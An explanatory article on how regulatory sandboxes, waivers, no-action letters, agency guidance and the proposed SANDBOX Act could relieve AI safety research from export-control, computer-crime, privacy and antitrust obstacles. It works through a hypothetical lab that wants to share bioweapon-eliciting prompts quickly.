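# Regulatory sandboxes and waivers for AI safety research

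## Which rules slow AI safety research, and what kinds of relief exist

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the ways an AI system can cause serious harm. It sometimes conflicts with laws written for other purposes, such as privacy statutes, computer-crime law, export controls and antitrust. Governments can clarify or relax these laws for a particular person or activity, through measures ranging from published guidance to statutory exceptions. The best known is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a regulator relaxes some rules or suspends some penalties while chosen participants test something under supervision. Regulators built most sandboxes for companies with a product to sell. Researchers who look for dangers have different needs, which the existing measures may not meet.

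In a hypothetical case, a lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) finds prompts that get several companies' models, including its own, to help with biological weapons. Its researchers want to share the prompts, the user conversations in which they appeared, and test results for one of the lab's unreleased models. They want to send these to a rival lab, an outside evaluator whose staff includes biologists from Britain and Canada, and a government institute that tests AI models. They want to do so this week, because anyone else could find the same prompts. The lab's lawyers see four bodies of law as obstacles.

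### The four bodies of law

Personal-data law applies to the user conversations. It protects people's control over who holds information about them and for what purpose. Users may have mentioned names, illnesses or employers, and none of them expected a rival lab to have their conversations.

Computer-misuse law, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the United States, prohibits accessing computer systems without the owner's permission. In copyright law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking the technical controls that protect software. A lab that bypassed the guardrails on other companies' models therefore has to consider whether it accessed a system without permission or broke a technical control.

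Controls on hazardous information protect the public by limiting who may receive the knowledge needed to make weapons. The controls that apply to the prompts and the models' answers are mainly export rules, which can apply even when nothing leaves the country.

Antitrust law protects customers from rivals who agree on prices, output or timing instead of competing. Test results on an unreleased model could show a rival how good the model is and roughly when it will launch, and such information helps competitors coordinate.

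### How much do these laws slow research?

The export rules are the best documented obstacle. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, trace the trouble to the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even across a desk in San Francisco. Two sets of regulations may apply:

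- The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover proprietary know-how for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. Certain biological know-how needs no licence if it goes to one of the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which work together against chemical and biological proliferation.
- The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover agents that someone has designed or modified for military use. Here almost every transfer to a foreigner needs authorisation, and the usual allowances for Britain, Canada and Australia leave out biological agents.

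Both regimes exempt information that is already public, but that exemption doesn't cover a lab's confidential test results. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish an evaluation in weeks. In the invented case, someone must first work out which regime the prompts' contents fall under, because that determines whether the evaluator's British biologist may read them this week.

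In 2026 the controls briefly applied to AI models themselves. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic could not limit its Fable 5 model to US citizens, so it switched off the affected models worldwide. The government restored access to the related Mythos 5 model for a limited set of vetted users on June 26, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. An evaluator outside the vetted group would have lost access like everyone else.

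The evidence on antitrust is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise in 2025 but tested only publicly available models. Felstead (2026) speculates in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes in-house lawyers who cannot clear researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies directly. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would exchange information on Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint non-profit.

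OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged the White House to have departments "provide exemptions, authorizations, or clarifications" for safety testing (Lehane, 2025). One of his examples was general export authorisations for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The other was immunity for companies that test, under strict containment and with protocols that a competent body has cleared, whether their models will produce child-abuse material.

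Most of these witnesses want the law changed. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam also works, and the institute advised on the antitrust bill that the Just Security article recommends. None of them counts how many tests labs delayed or dropped. Their reading of the export regulations is stronger evidence than the reports of nervous lawyers because it is specific enough for anyone to check against the text. However, legal caution leaves little evidence outside a company.

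### The forms of relief

Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, addressed to everyone. An individual advice letter gives one applicant such a reading for one plan. For example, a business review letter from the US Justice Department states whether the department would challenge a proposed joint activity. In a no-action letter, a regulator states that it does not intend to act against the conduct described. A waiver suspends a named rule for a named person for a set time, usually on conditions. A sandbox normally combines several of these with supervision. Under a safe harbor, anyone whose conduct meets conditions set in advance faces no penalty. A statutory exemption is an exception in the law itself.

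| Form of relief | Who grants it | How fast | Whom it binds | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The agency that enforces the law | No fixed time, and nobody has to apply | Strictly nobody, though the agency normally keeps to it until it withdraws it | Other agencies, states and private plaintiffs; courts may read the law differently |
| Individual advice letter | The agency or its staff | Often months for an antitrust letter, according to Just Security | The office that signs it | The same as for guidance |
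| No-action letter | The agency or its staff | Usually no deadline | The office that signs it, sometimes the whole agency | The same as for guidance |
| Waiver | An agency with legal power to grant it | A month or more for a US export licence, the nearest parallel | The agency; courts apply the rule as waived | Other agencies, states, and plaintiffs who rely on other laws |
| Sandbox | One or more regulators, sometimes under a special statute | About half a year from plan to opening in the UK, then an application for each test | The regulators that take part | Everyone else, often including customers |
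| Safe harbor | A legislature, an agency, or a company that gives up its own claims | A company can promise at once; a rule or statute takes far longer | Its maker; also courts and plaintiffs if it stands in a statute | Anyone with a claim outside its terms |
| Statutory exemption | The legislature | 20 months after agency guidance, in the cybersecurity case of 2015 | Agencies, courts and private plaintiffs; states if the text covers state law | Anyone with a claim outside its terms |

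Forms of relief differ greatly in strength, which their names don't make clear. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, defines three kinds of letter in its rule *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). An exemptive letter, which is effectively a waiver, binds the whole Commission. A no-action letter binds only the division that wrote it, so the Commission may still bring a case. An interpretative letter also binds only the division that wrote it, but people other than the addressee may rely on it.

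Some conditions in the same rule would cause problems for a safety researcher. Staff will not answer hypothetical questions or questions from unnamed applicants. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they will not cover conduct that is already over, and their silence does not count as approval. If a technology regulator adopted those terms, the lab in the invented case could ask about sending the prompts but not about having already extracted answers from its rivals' models.

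Companies can also offer limited relief. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies promise to protect outside researchers who attack a model in good faith to find its weaknesses from legal action and from losing their accounts. The companies would not be the sole judges of good faith. Such a promise could protect a lab from each rival that made it, but not from prosecution or from legal claims by users whose conversations the lab had shared.

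Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of guidance that fell short. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. According to Just Security, doubt remained because such a statement does not protect companies from private plaintiffs or claims under state law, so Congress enacted an antitrust exemption in December 2015.

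### Why an agency can relax a rule but not a statute

A statute is law that the legislature passes, and a rule, or regulation, is law that an agency makes under authority from a statute. The agency can change its own rule through the proper procedure, and it can excuse someone from the rule if it also has the power to grant waivers. It cannot excuse anyone from the statute on its own authority, because all its authority comes from the legislature. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), reminded federal agencies that they "cannot issue waivers or exemptions unless authorized by law", and may not issue them arbitrarily even then.

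An agency almost always has enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which breaches it pursues. Conduct that an agency chooses to ignore is still unlawful, and a later official may decide to pursue it.

Legislatures sometimes delegate the power to relax a statute. Congress did so in section 1201 of the DMCA, which lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. AI researchers petitioned for one, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Librarian refused, partly because the Copyright Office had concluded that the section does not cover common techniques, such as prompts that bypass a model's guardrails. This clarification helps researchers who use those techniques, but other techniques, and anything the CFAA covers, still carry legal risk.

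Applied to the invented case, the distinction gives each problem a different address:

- The EAR and ITAR are regulations, so the Commerce and State Departments could write an exception for safety evaluations themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exactly that, for approved organisations and foreign specialists from low-risk countries.
- The CFAA is a statute. The Justice Department has a charging policy that protects good-faith security researchers, but a company that wants to bring its own claim can ignore it.
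- The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, is also a statute, and the enforcement agencies can only declare their own intentions.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is legislation despite its name, so a national privacy regulator has no general power to set it aside.

A letter that solves one of these problems does not solve the other three. The SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill, is attractive partly because it would have a White House office coordinate requests across federal agencies.

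### Where sandboxes came from, and whom they serve

The regulatory sandbox comes from British financial regulation. In November 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported to the Treasury on whether firms could test new services in a "safe space" without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) set out four tools: restricted authorisation for firms not yet licensed, no-action letters, individual guidance and waivers. The FCA could waive a rule only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver did not harm the FCA's own objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law. Its no-action letters did not change firms' liability to their customers.

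The FCA planned to open the scheme in spring 2016, and others soon copied it. Arizona and Wyoming created the first American versions, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. EU law now requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains. By July 2026, the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counted 263 sandboxes in 93 countries, 90 of them for AI. That count is generous because a sandbox can qualify by offering controlled testing with safeguards, even if no law is relaxed.

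Nearly all of these schemes are designed for firms with a product. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* describes authorities that engage firms to test "innovative products or services". The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists five criteria for entering the British scheme, which required a firm to show an identifiable benefit to consumers and be ready to test. The lab with the dangerous prompts has no consumers and no product to launch.

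Product sandboxes also fit safety research poorly in more basic ways. A company in a sandbox tests its own system, while a safety researcher often needs to test somebody else's. A product trial ends in a decision about whether to sell, but a safety finding is worth little until it reaches the people who can fix the fault, and the law often restricts sharing it. A company recovers the cost of applying to a sandbox by getting to market sooner, whereas a lab that warns its rivals mostly benefits other people. Tests on an unreleased model serve both safety and the launch, so a regulator would have to decide how much of such mixed work to cover.

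### Speed against consent

To help manage risk, the FCA considered testing only on customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial, and requiring firms to compensate losses. Neither idea would be easy to apply to the lab. It could in theory ask its users before sharing their conversations, although some of them may have been seeking a weapon. But it cannot ask everyone who would be in danger if the prompts leaked, and no compensation fund would be adequate for a biological attack.

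Privacy advocates also distrust efforts to relax rules for AI. When OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked the public which rules hinder the "development, deployment, and adoption" of AI, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, told it to withdraw the inquiry and address the harms that AI already causes. ACUS warns that if an agency excuses some companies and not others, it may show favouritism or appear to. Even Bloomfield and colleagues, who want relief, think export controls do some good. A developer might breach them by releasing a model that gives controlled information to foreign users, so labs have a reason to test before release.

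But delay also puts people at risk who never agreed to it, because several models keep answering the prompts while the lawyers work. The lab can make it less risky to share the prompts quickly by sending them without the conversations or the results on the unreleased model. The prompts alone raise few questions about personal data and reveal almost nothing about the lab's commercial plans to a rival. The remaining question is mostly about export rules, and the two departments that wrote those rules could act without waiting for Congress.

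## How a regulator can clarify a rule quickly

An agency can help researchers quickly without changing the text of a rule. It can publish its interpretation of the rule, answer one applicant's question, or announce that it will not penalize certain violations. Each of these can take days or weeks, while a new regulation usually takes months or years. However, they are easier to reverse than a regulation and give researchers less protection in court.

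### Published guidance

A US agency normally has to publish a draft regulation and consider the public's comments before adopting the final text. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts two kinds of guidance from this "notice-and-comment" procedure: interpretive rules, which explain what the agency thinks an existing law means, and general statements of policy, which explain how it plans to use its discretion. An agency can therefore publish either kind as soon as its officials agree on the wording, but neither may create a new legal duty.

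Guidance that answered a narrow question could help the lab that has the dangerous prompts. For instance, the Commerce Department could explain when a model's answer only repeats a published laboratory method, and so counts as already public and free of export controls. A one-page explanation would serve every lab and evaluator.

Withdrawing guidance is just as easy. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, revoked nearly 70 documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect the day it was published. In it, the bureau dismissed the idea that companies had relied on the documents, because "parties understand that guidance is generally non-binding". In one especially confusing reversal, the notice withdrew both a 2020 opinion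 on wage advances and the bureau's January 2025 rescission of that opinion.

Guidance can still matter after a regulator withdraws it. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted the CFPB's former positions.

### Individual advice

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, runs a free *Innovation advice service* for organisations with new uses for personal data. An organisation sends a specific question about something it has not yet launched. The ICO replies within three working days to check that it has understood the question, and aims to answer in 10 to 15 working days once the organisation has confirmed. The answer is informal and not legally binding.

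The ICO rejects broad questions, such as what a company must do to make an AI service lawful. It would accept a question about whether an AI supplier is a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, or a "processor", which only follows a client's instructions.

The ICO also publishes the questions and answers without naming the organisations that asked. Several entries in the ICO's *Previously asked questions* bear on the lab's user conversations:

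- One organisation asked whether it could share personal data to improve an AI model. The ICO said that the law allows sharing if it is fair and proportionate. The organisation had to identify a lawful basis first and should anonymise the data if it could. If it could not, the ICO recommended a written agreement with the recipient.
- An AI supplier that trains its own model on a client's data, without the client's involvement, becomes a separate controller. A rival lab that used the conversations to repair its own model would probably be in the same position, with legal duties of its own.
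- Another organisation wanted to give researchers free text after removing at least 95% of labelled identifiers and checking the rest by hand. The ICO suggested also looking for details of appearance, mental capacity and social identity. It recommended a "motivated intruder" test, in which trained staff try to identify people using everything a real attacker could get.

The lab could apply this advice today without asking anybody, but it would have to be careful. The ICO has had the answers under review since a new data law passed in June 2025, and the latest update it lists is from April 2024.

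The lab's own question might not qualify, because the service is for a new "product, service, or business model" and a warning to a rival is none of these. The lab could argue that it does qualify, since the ICO also defines innovation more broadly on the same page, as a new or significantly adapted way of using personal data. But it would still wait about three weeks for an answer it needs in days.

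In a January letter to ministers, the UK's ICO (2026) described work on a statutory code of practice for AI and automated decisions. Courts must take such a code into account where it is relevant, which they need not do with an informal answer. However, the code is slower to produce because it needs secondary legislation.

The lab's problem also falls under several regulators. The British government's advisory AI Growth Lab, which the ICO (2026) welcomed in June, is meant to give companies joint advice on how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. It starts with legal services and conveyancing, which are unrelated to biological weapons.

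### Announced enforcement discretion: telehealth in 2020

A regulator can move quickly in an emergency. On March 17, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would waive potential penalties for doctors who saw patients over ordinary video apps. Many of these apps lacked the safeguards that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires. According to HHS's *OCR Announces Notification of Enforcement Discretion for Telehealth Remote Communications* (2020), the change took effect immediately and covered widely available apps such as FaceTime and Skype, provided that doctors used them in good faith.

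The relief applied to any treatment or diagnosis, whether or not the patient might have COVID-19, as the law firm Hunton explained in *Telehealth Communications During Pandemic* (2020). HHS issued further guidance three days later, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *OCR Issues Guidance on Telehealth Remote Communications* (2020). The formal notice did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until April 21, five weeks after doctors had started to rely on the relief.

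HHS tied the notice to the public health emergency, so it lasted more than three years, until the emergency expired on May 11, 2023. HHS then gave doctors another 90 days, until August 9, to move to services that complied with HIPAA.

Telehealth suited this kind of notice. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so HHS's promise not to impose penalties removed most of the legal risk, although state attorneys general can enforce HIPAA and patients may have claims under state law. A similar promise would give less protection in antitrust, where customers can sue for three times their losses. The pandemic also gave HHS a natural end date for the notice. A notice for AI safety research would need a fixed expiry date, because there will be no official end to dangerous model behaviour.

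### The consumer finance bureau's no-action letters

The CFPB tried to relax enforcement company by company, rather than for a whole profession at once as HHS had done. It adopted its first no-action letter policy in February 2016, 16 months after proposing it. Staff would state only that they had "no present intention" to act against a product. Bankers were unimpressed, and the ABA Banking Journal headlined its article *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing 'No-Action' Letter Policy* (2016). In its *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019), the bureau acknowledged that it had designed the scheme to produce only a few letters a year.

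In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a letter to Upstart, a company that used AI to assess borrowers for banks. The bureau committed not to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, against Upstart's model.

In September 2019 the bureau replaced its policy with a more generous one. The new policy promised that the bureau itself would not act, and that it would decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, according to the law firm Orrick (2019). The bureau renewed Upstart's letter in November 2020, and Upstart went public the next month at a value of $1.88 billion.

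The arrangement ended in June 2022. According to the bureau's account in the Federal Register (2025), outsiders took the letter as an official endorsement of Upstart's model, although other companies had similar ones. An independent monitor reported that the model put Black applicants at a significant disadvantage. When Upstart wanted to make large changes to the model, the bureau could not review them in time, so the company asked to give up its letter and the bureau agreed.

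The bureau let the whole policy expire on September 30, 2022. *CFPB ending no action letter sandbox policies* (2022), from the community bankers' association ICBA, reported that the bureau had concluded the letters did not encourage innovation that helped consumers. The bureau revived the letters on January 10, 2025, ten days before a change of president. Berry's *CFPB issues new fintech sandbox and no-action letter policy* said the next administration was expected to rescind them, and the administration did so in the mass withdrawal of May 12. The revived policy lasted four months, and its terms allowed 60 days for public comment on each application.

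Those terms are still a useful draft for anyone designing a letter for safety researchers, partly because some of them would fail:

- Applicants had to prove that their product met an unmet consumer need, which would shut out the lab.
- The bureau would post each application online for comment. It could withhold confidential details, but 60 days is too long to leave a fault open that others could find.
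- A letter lapsed after two years, or as soon as the company materially changed the product. Labs change their models often, so a safety letter should describe the research method and its precautions, and leave the model version out.
- The bureau would not approve a letter for a single firm, and would invite competitors to apply. This suits safety research well, since the lab that sends a finding and the rival that receives it both need cover.

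The terms also protected companies that relied on a letter better than the 2016 terms had. If the bureau ended a letter, it would not normally punish the company for what it had done under that letter. The bureau made exceptions for companies whose failure to follow the terms in good faith had harmed consumers, and for letters it should never have granted.

The bureau started one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). A company may still need a letter, because a new director could pursue old conduct until the time limit for bringing a case runs out.

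### Why courts and private plaintiffs can disregard a regulator

When an agency issues a no-action letter, it is deciding how to use its own staff and budget, and US courts rarely interfere with such decisions. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which the CFPB cited in support of its letters. But a private plaintiff's right to sue comes from the legislature, so the agency cannot waive it. The bureau wrote in its 2025 Federal Register policy that a letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" states or private plaintiffs.

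Guidance has a little more influence in court, because a judge may find the agency's reasoning convincing. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new.

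The decision had little direct effect on informal guidance and staff letters, which had seldom qualified for *Chevron* deference. But agencies did lose a way to make their readings more secure. Before 2024, an agency whose guidance seemed vulnerable could put the same reading through notice-and-comment, and courts would usually accept it. Now courts may treat even a reading adopted that way as only a persuasive argument, unless Congress gave the agency power to settle the point. They will not find it very persuasive if the agency has reversed itself as often as the CFPB did.

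The weight a court would give an agency's clarification therefore differs among the lab's four problems. Courts may still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, under a separate doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019 but has not abolished. A clarification of the export regulations by the departments that wrote them would carry some weight. A charging policy under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or a business review letter under the Sherman Act, would carry less, because each interprets a statute.

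The Truth in Lending Act protects a lender that followed an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Sherman Act have no similar clause. If Congress added one to each, an agency could clarify the law quickly without leaving researchers exposed to private claims.

### Do private letters favour companies with good lawyers?

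Consumer advocates raised this objection as soon as the CFPB relaxed its policy. *CFPB finalizes policy that gives companies a private channel to seek approvals* (2019), from the National Consumer Law Center, states the complaint in its title. The bureau eventually shared some of this concern, and its 2025 terms generally barred its former attorneys from representing applicants, in case they used old connections to win special treatment.

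A regulator can publish its letters with confidential details removed. The ICO publishes its answers this way, so a small research group can read the answers to a large company's questions for free. Publication could work for dangerous research too. In a redacted letter, the regulator might say that the applicant may send prompts that produce controlled biological information to a vetted evaluator, and list the precautions, without including the prompts.

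A regulator that receives a good question from one lab should turn the answer into guidance that everyone who meets the same conditions can rely on. Publishing the reply to that lab is not enough. The CFPB also intended to publish its letters under the 2019 policy, yet Upstart still gained an advantage because competitors could read its letter but not rely on it.

### Who could help the lab this week?

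Government AI institutes test models for exactly these dangers, but their legal authority is too narrow for them to give the lab a dependable reading of the four bodies of law in its way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a standards agency within the Commerce Department, can advise on good testing practice, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export regulations. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body, and the ICO handles data protection questions in Britain. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, but it cannot authorise a departure from privacy law. Any of the three could still support the lab's account of why the research matters.

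The Bureau of Industry and Security could interpret its own regulations, but they allow it 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion. The State Department would have to deal separately with anything under its military rules. The lab could meanwhile use the ICO's published answers to anonymise the conversations, but it could not get a formal answer on the prompts before the week was over. Guidance would help only if the bureau and the State Department had published it before the lab found the prompts, with conditions clear enough for the lab's lawyers to apply on their own.

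## How a company applies for a waiver in the United States

A company that needs an exemption from a rule, not just an explanation of it, has to apply for a waiver, and the United States has no general procedure for doing so. A company whose plan conflicts with the rules of two agencies has to apply to each, and either agency may lack the power to grant a waiver.

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a single procedure for federal AI waivers. His bill, the U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), would send every request through OSTP, the White House science office. Congress has not passed the bill, but its text details how such a waiver could work. Utah and Texas already run narrower schemes under state law.

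### What an application contains

Under the bill, a company would list each rule it wants waived or changed and explain why. It would describe the AI product, service or "development method" it plans to test, state how long it needs, and argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. The risks that count are injury or death, physical damage to a consumer's property or assets, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The company would have to explain how it would reduce each one.

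The company must also disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers and directors. It needs a business in the United States, or a plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It must also accept that every rule will apply again when the waiver ends.

OSTP could help applicants with the form, for instance by working out which rules apply and which agencies enforce them. This would be valuable to a small research group that doesn't know whether the Commerce Department or the State Department controls a particular laboratory method.

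Companies already have rules in mind for waivers. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) gives examples from the replies to OSTP's inquiry into rules that hinder AI. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted the Federal Reserve to keep generative AI outside its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. Granting either request would make AI easier to use in business but would not help anyone test it for danger.

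### From application to waiver

An application would go through four steps:

1. OSTP forwards the complete application within 14 days to every agency that enforces one of the listed rules.
2. Each agency asks companies and technical experts for their views, weighs the benefits of the plan against its risks, and approves or refuses within 90 days. It can request one extension of 30 days.
3. If the agencies disagree, OSTP approves the application in part and specifies which rules the waiver covers.
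4. OSTP gives the company a written agreement within 45 days of the approval. The waiver takes effect once the company has entered into the agreement with OSTP and the agency.

An agency that misses its deadline does not stop the application. OSTP must presume that the agency has no objection, and may proceed.

If an agency would accept a safer version of the plan, it can recommend changes. The company then has 60 days to revise its application, and the agency has up to 60 more days to decide. A company can also appeal a refusal to OSTP, which has 60 days to determine whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. If OSTP finds that it has, OSTP approves the application itself.

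| What happens | Days allowed | Total | Total with the agency's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency approves | 14 + 90 + 45 | 149 | 179 |
| The agency refuses and OSTP approves on appeal | 14 + 90 + 60 + 45 | 209 | 239 |
| The agency asks for changes, then approves | 14 + 90 + 60 + 60 + 45 | 269 | 299 |

These totals use the longest time the bill allows for each step, so a quick agency could shorten them considerably. They leave out the time a company spends writing an appeal, which has no deadline. They also assume that the programme is already running, though OSTP would have a year after the bill became law to set it up.

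If the Commerce Department agreed to waive its export rules but the State Department refused, the lab with the dangerous prompts could share only those that fell under the Commerce rules. It would still have to work out which department's rules applied to each prompt, which is the work it most wanted to avoid.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times for two years each, for a maximum of ten years. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025) gives the maximum as twelve years, but that is the life of the whole programme. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed, or the company had broken its agreement and could not put the breach right. The agency that wrote the suspended rule would have no vote on renewals.

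In *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe describes the scheme as, in effect, a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion. The bill prevents agencies from punishing a company for breaching the listed rules while its waiver is in effect, but leaves open whether they could pursue the same conduct after the waiver expires. Before relying on a federal waiver, a lab would want the protection for past conduct that the consumer finance bureau offered in its 2025 terms.

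### Does safety research qualify?

The programme's stated purposes are to encourage new AI products and methods, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, but not to find out whether a model is dangerous.

A safety researcher might qualify anyway. The application form lists five possible benefits, and the applicant needs only one. Most are commercial, such as creating jobs or making the applicant's business more efficient, but the last is to "further the innovation or development of artificial intelligence". A lab could reasonably argue that developing a model includes finding its faults, although an agency that took the programme's purposes seriously could reasonably disagree.

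The lab's own plan has further problems:

- **Testing other companies' models.** Nothing in the bill requires that the product under test belong to the applicant. However, the applicant's American business must be the place from which it deploys the product or method, which is an odd requirement for a university or an outside evaluator. An evaluator could try to present its testing procedure as an AI development method, which the bill defines as a business model or production method that uses AI.
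- **Sharing what the tests found.** Waivers are for testing, experimenting and offering products to consumers. Sending prompts to an evaluator might count as part of a test. Sending them to a rival so that it can repair its model is harder to fit in.
- **Keeping the application secret.** The agency has to consult companies and technical experts about each plan. The bill protects trade secrets and other confidential business information from forced publication, but it has no equivalent protection for dangerous information. The lab would have to describe its work without including a single prompt.

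The bill also covers only some of the laws that restrict the lab. OSTP and the agencies could waive almost any federal regulation, as well as guidance and published answers to frequently asked questions. That appears to include both sets of export regulations. But as Kraus notes, they could not waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or remove consumers' right to sue. The Sherman Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still apply. A waiver would lift both criminal and civil enforcement of a rule listed in it, but it could not legalise conduct that Congress has made a crime.

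How much a company gains from a waiver depends on how Congress wrote the statute behind the rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of reasons when a lender refuses them credit, so waiving the matching regulation would leave the Chamber of Commerce's members with the same duty. By contrast, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) prohibits companies from collecting children's data in ways that break the Federal Trade Commission's regulations, so a company with a waiver from those regulations would have few duties left. Export control resembles COPPA because the regulations contain most of the detail about who may receive what. An export control waiver could therefore help biosecurity research substantially, but it could also do serious damage if the wrong applicant received it.

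The more basic obstacle is time, because the lab wants to send its prompts this week and the standard route could take 149 days. The bill would help only a lab that applied before it found anything, for permission to share a whole class of test results with named recipients under fixed precautions. Such a lab could then use the waiver for every finding over the next two years.

### Waivers that OSTP requests itself

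OSTP could also apply for a waiver on its own initiative whenever its director believes the waiver would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. The agencies would review this application in the same way and by the same deadlines. If they approved it, OSTP would publish the waiver in the Federal Register, and anyone could then apply to use it by signing an agreement.

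A waiver that OSTP requests, and that any qualifying lab or evaluator can join, would suit safety research better than individual applications. OSTP could ask the Commerce and State Departments to waive the "deemed export" rule for safety evaluations, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Both the lab that shares a finding and the rival that receives it could join. A research group would not have to draft its own case about jobs or consumer benefits, and no lab would gain the kind of advantage over competitors that Upstart had. It is uncertain how long joining would take, because the bill leaves that procedure to OSTP.

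An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that when an agency refuses OSTP's request, OSTP both writes the response to the agency's objections and decides whether that response is good enough. Kraus calls such a refusal a "quite surmountable" obstacle. Depending on their priorities, a future director could use this power to get safety testing past a slow export office or to suspend safety rules for the whole industry.

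### The dispute over silence and the override

Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected on the day Cruz introduced the bill. Its statement, *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, slightly overstated the bill's effect when it warned that companies would receive waivers automatically if an agency failed to act within 90 days. If an agency doesn't respond, OSTP "may proceed" but doesn't have to, and the head of the agency is still a party to the written agreement.

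But the bill's wording supports Public Citizen's concern in a way its statement did not mention. The agreement has to include terms that reduce the risks the agency listed when it recorded its decision, and an agency that never answered has listed none. The company would still have to report harmful incidents, and OSTP could add its own conditions, but OSTP would not have to require any precautions. The bill also lists decisions that people may challenge in court, such as an agency's recorded decision or a renewal, and the list does not include a waiver that results from silence. Opponents would have to persuade a judge that the general law on court review of agencies covers it.

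Deadlines help applicants because a company can plan around a refusal more easily than around no answer, though a deadline does not guarantee approval. The chip designer Arm supported the bill because a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty, according to *WTAS* ("what they are saying"), a collection of endorsements that the committee published.

Approving an application by default when the office misses its deadline is tolerable if the possible harm is small or repairable, but it is a bad rule for dangerous biological information. An office with too few biologists is likely to miss its deadline on the applications that need a biologist, and nobody can take back a leaked prompt. Congress could keep the default for most applications and require the office to make a decision whenever the applicant lists a risk of injury or death.

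The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected mainly that OSTP could overrule independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. It called the bill a "sweetheart deal" for executives with friends in the administration. It also warned that companies could obtain waivers from COPPA. This is largely right, because COPPA takes effect mostly through the Commission's regulations, which could be waived, although the statute itself could not.

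The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, added in a letter that agencies would have to consult companies and experts but not the people whom a test might harm. Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and EPIC, a privacy group, all signed the letter, so these criticisms are not independent. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, argued that details throughout the bill favour applicants. For example, an agency has to write much more to refuse an application than to approve one, because a refusal must explain how likely the harm is and why the agency could not approve part of the plan.

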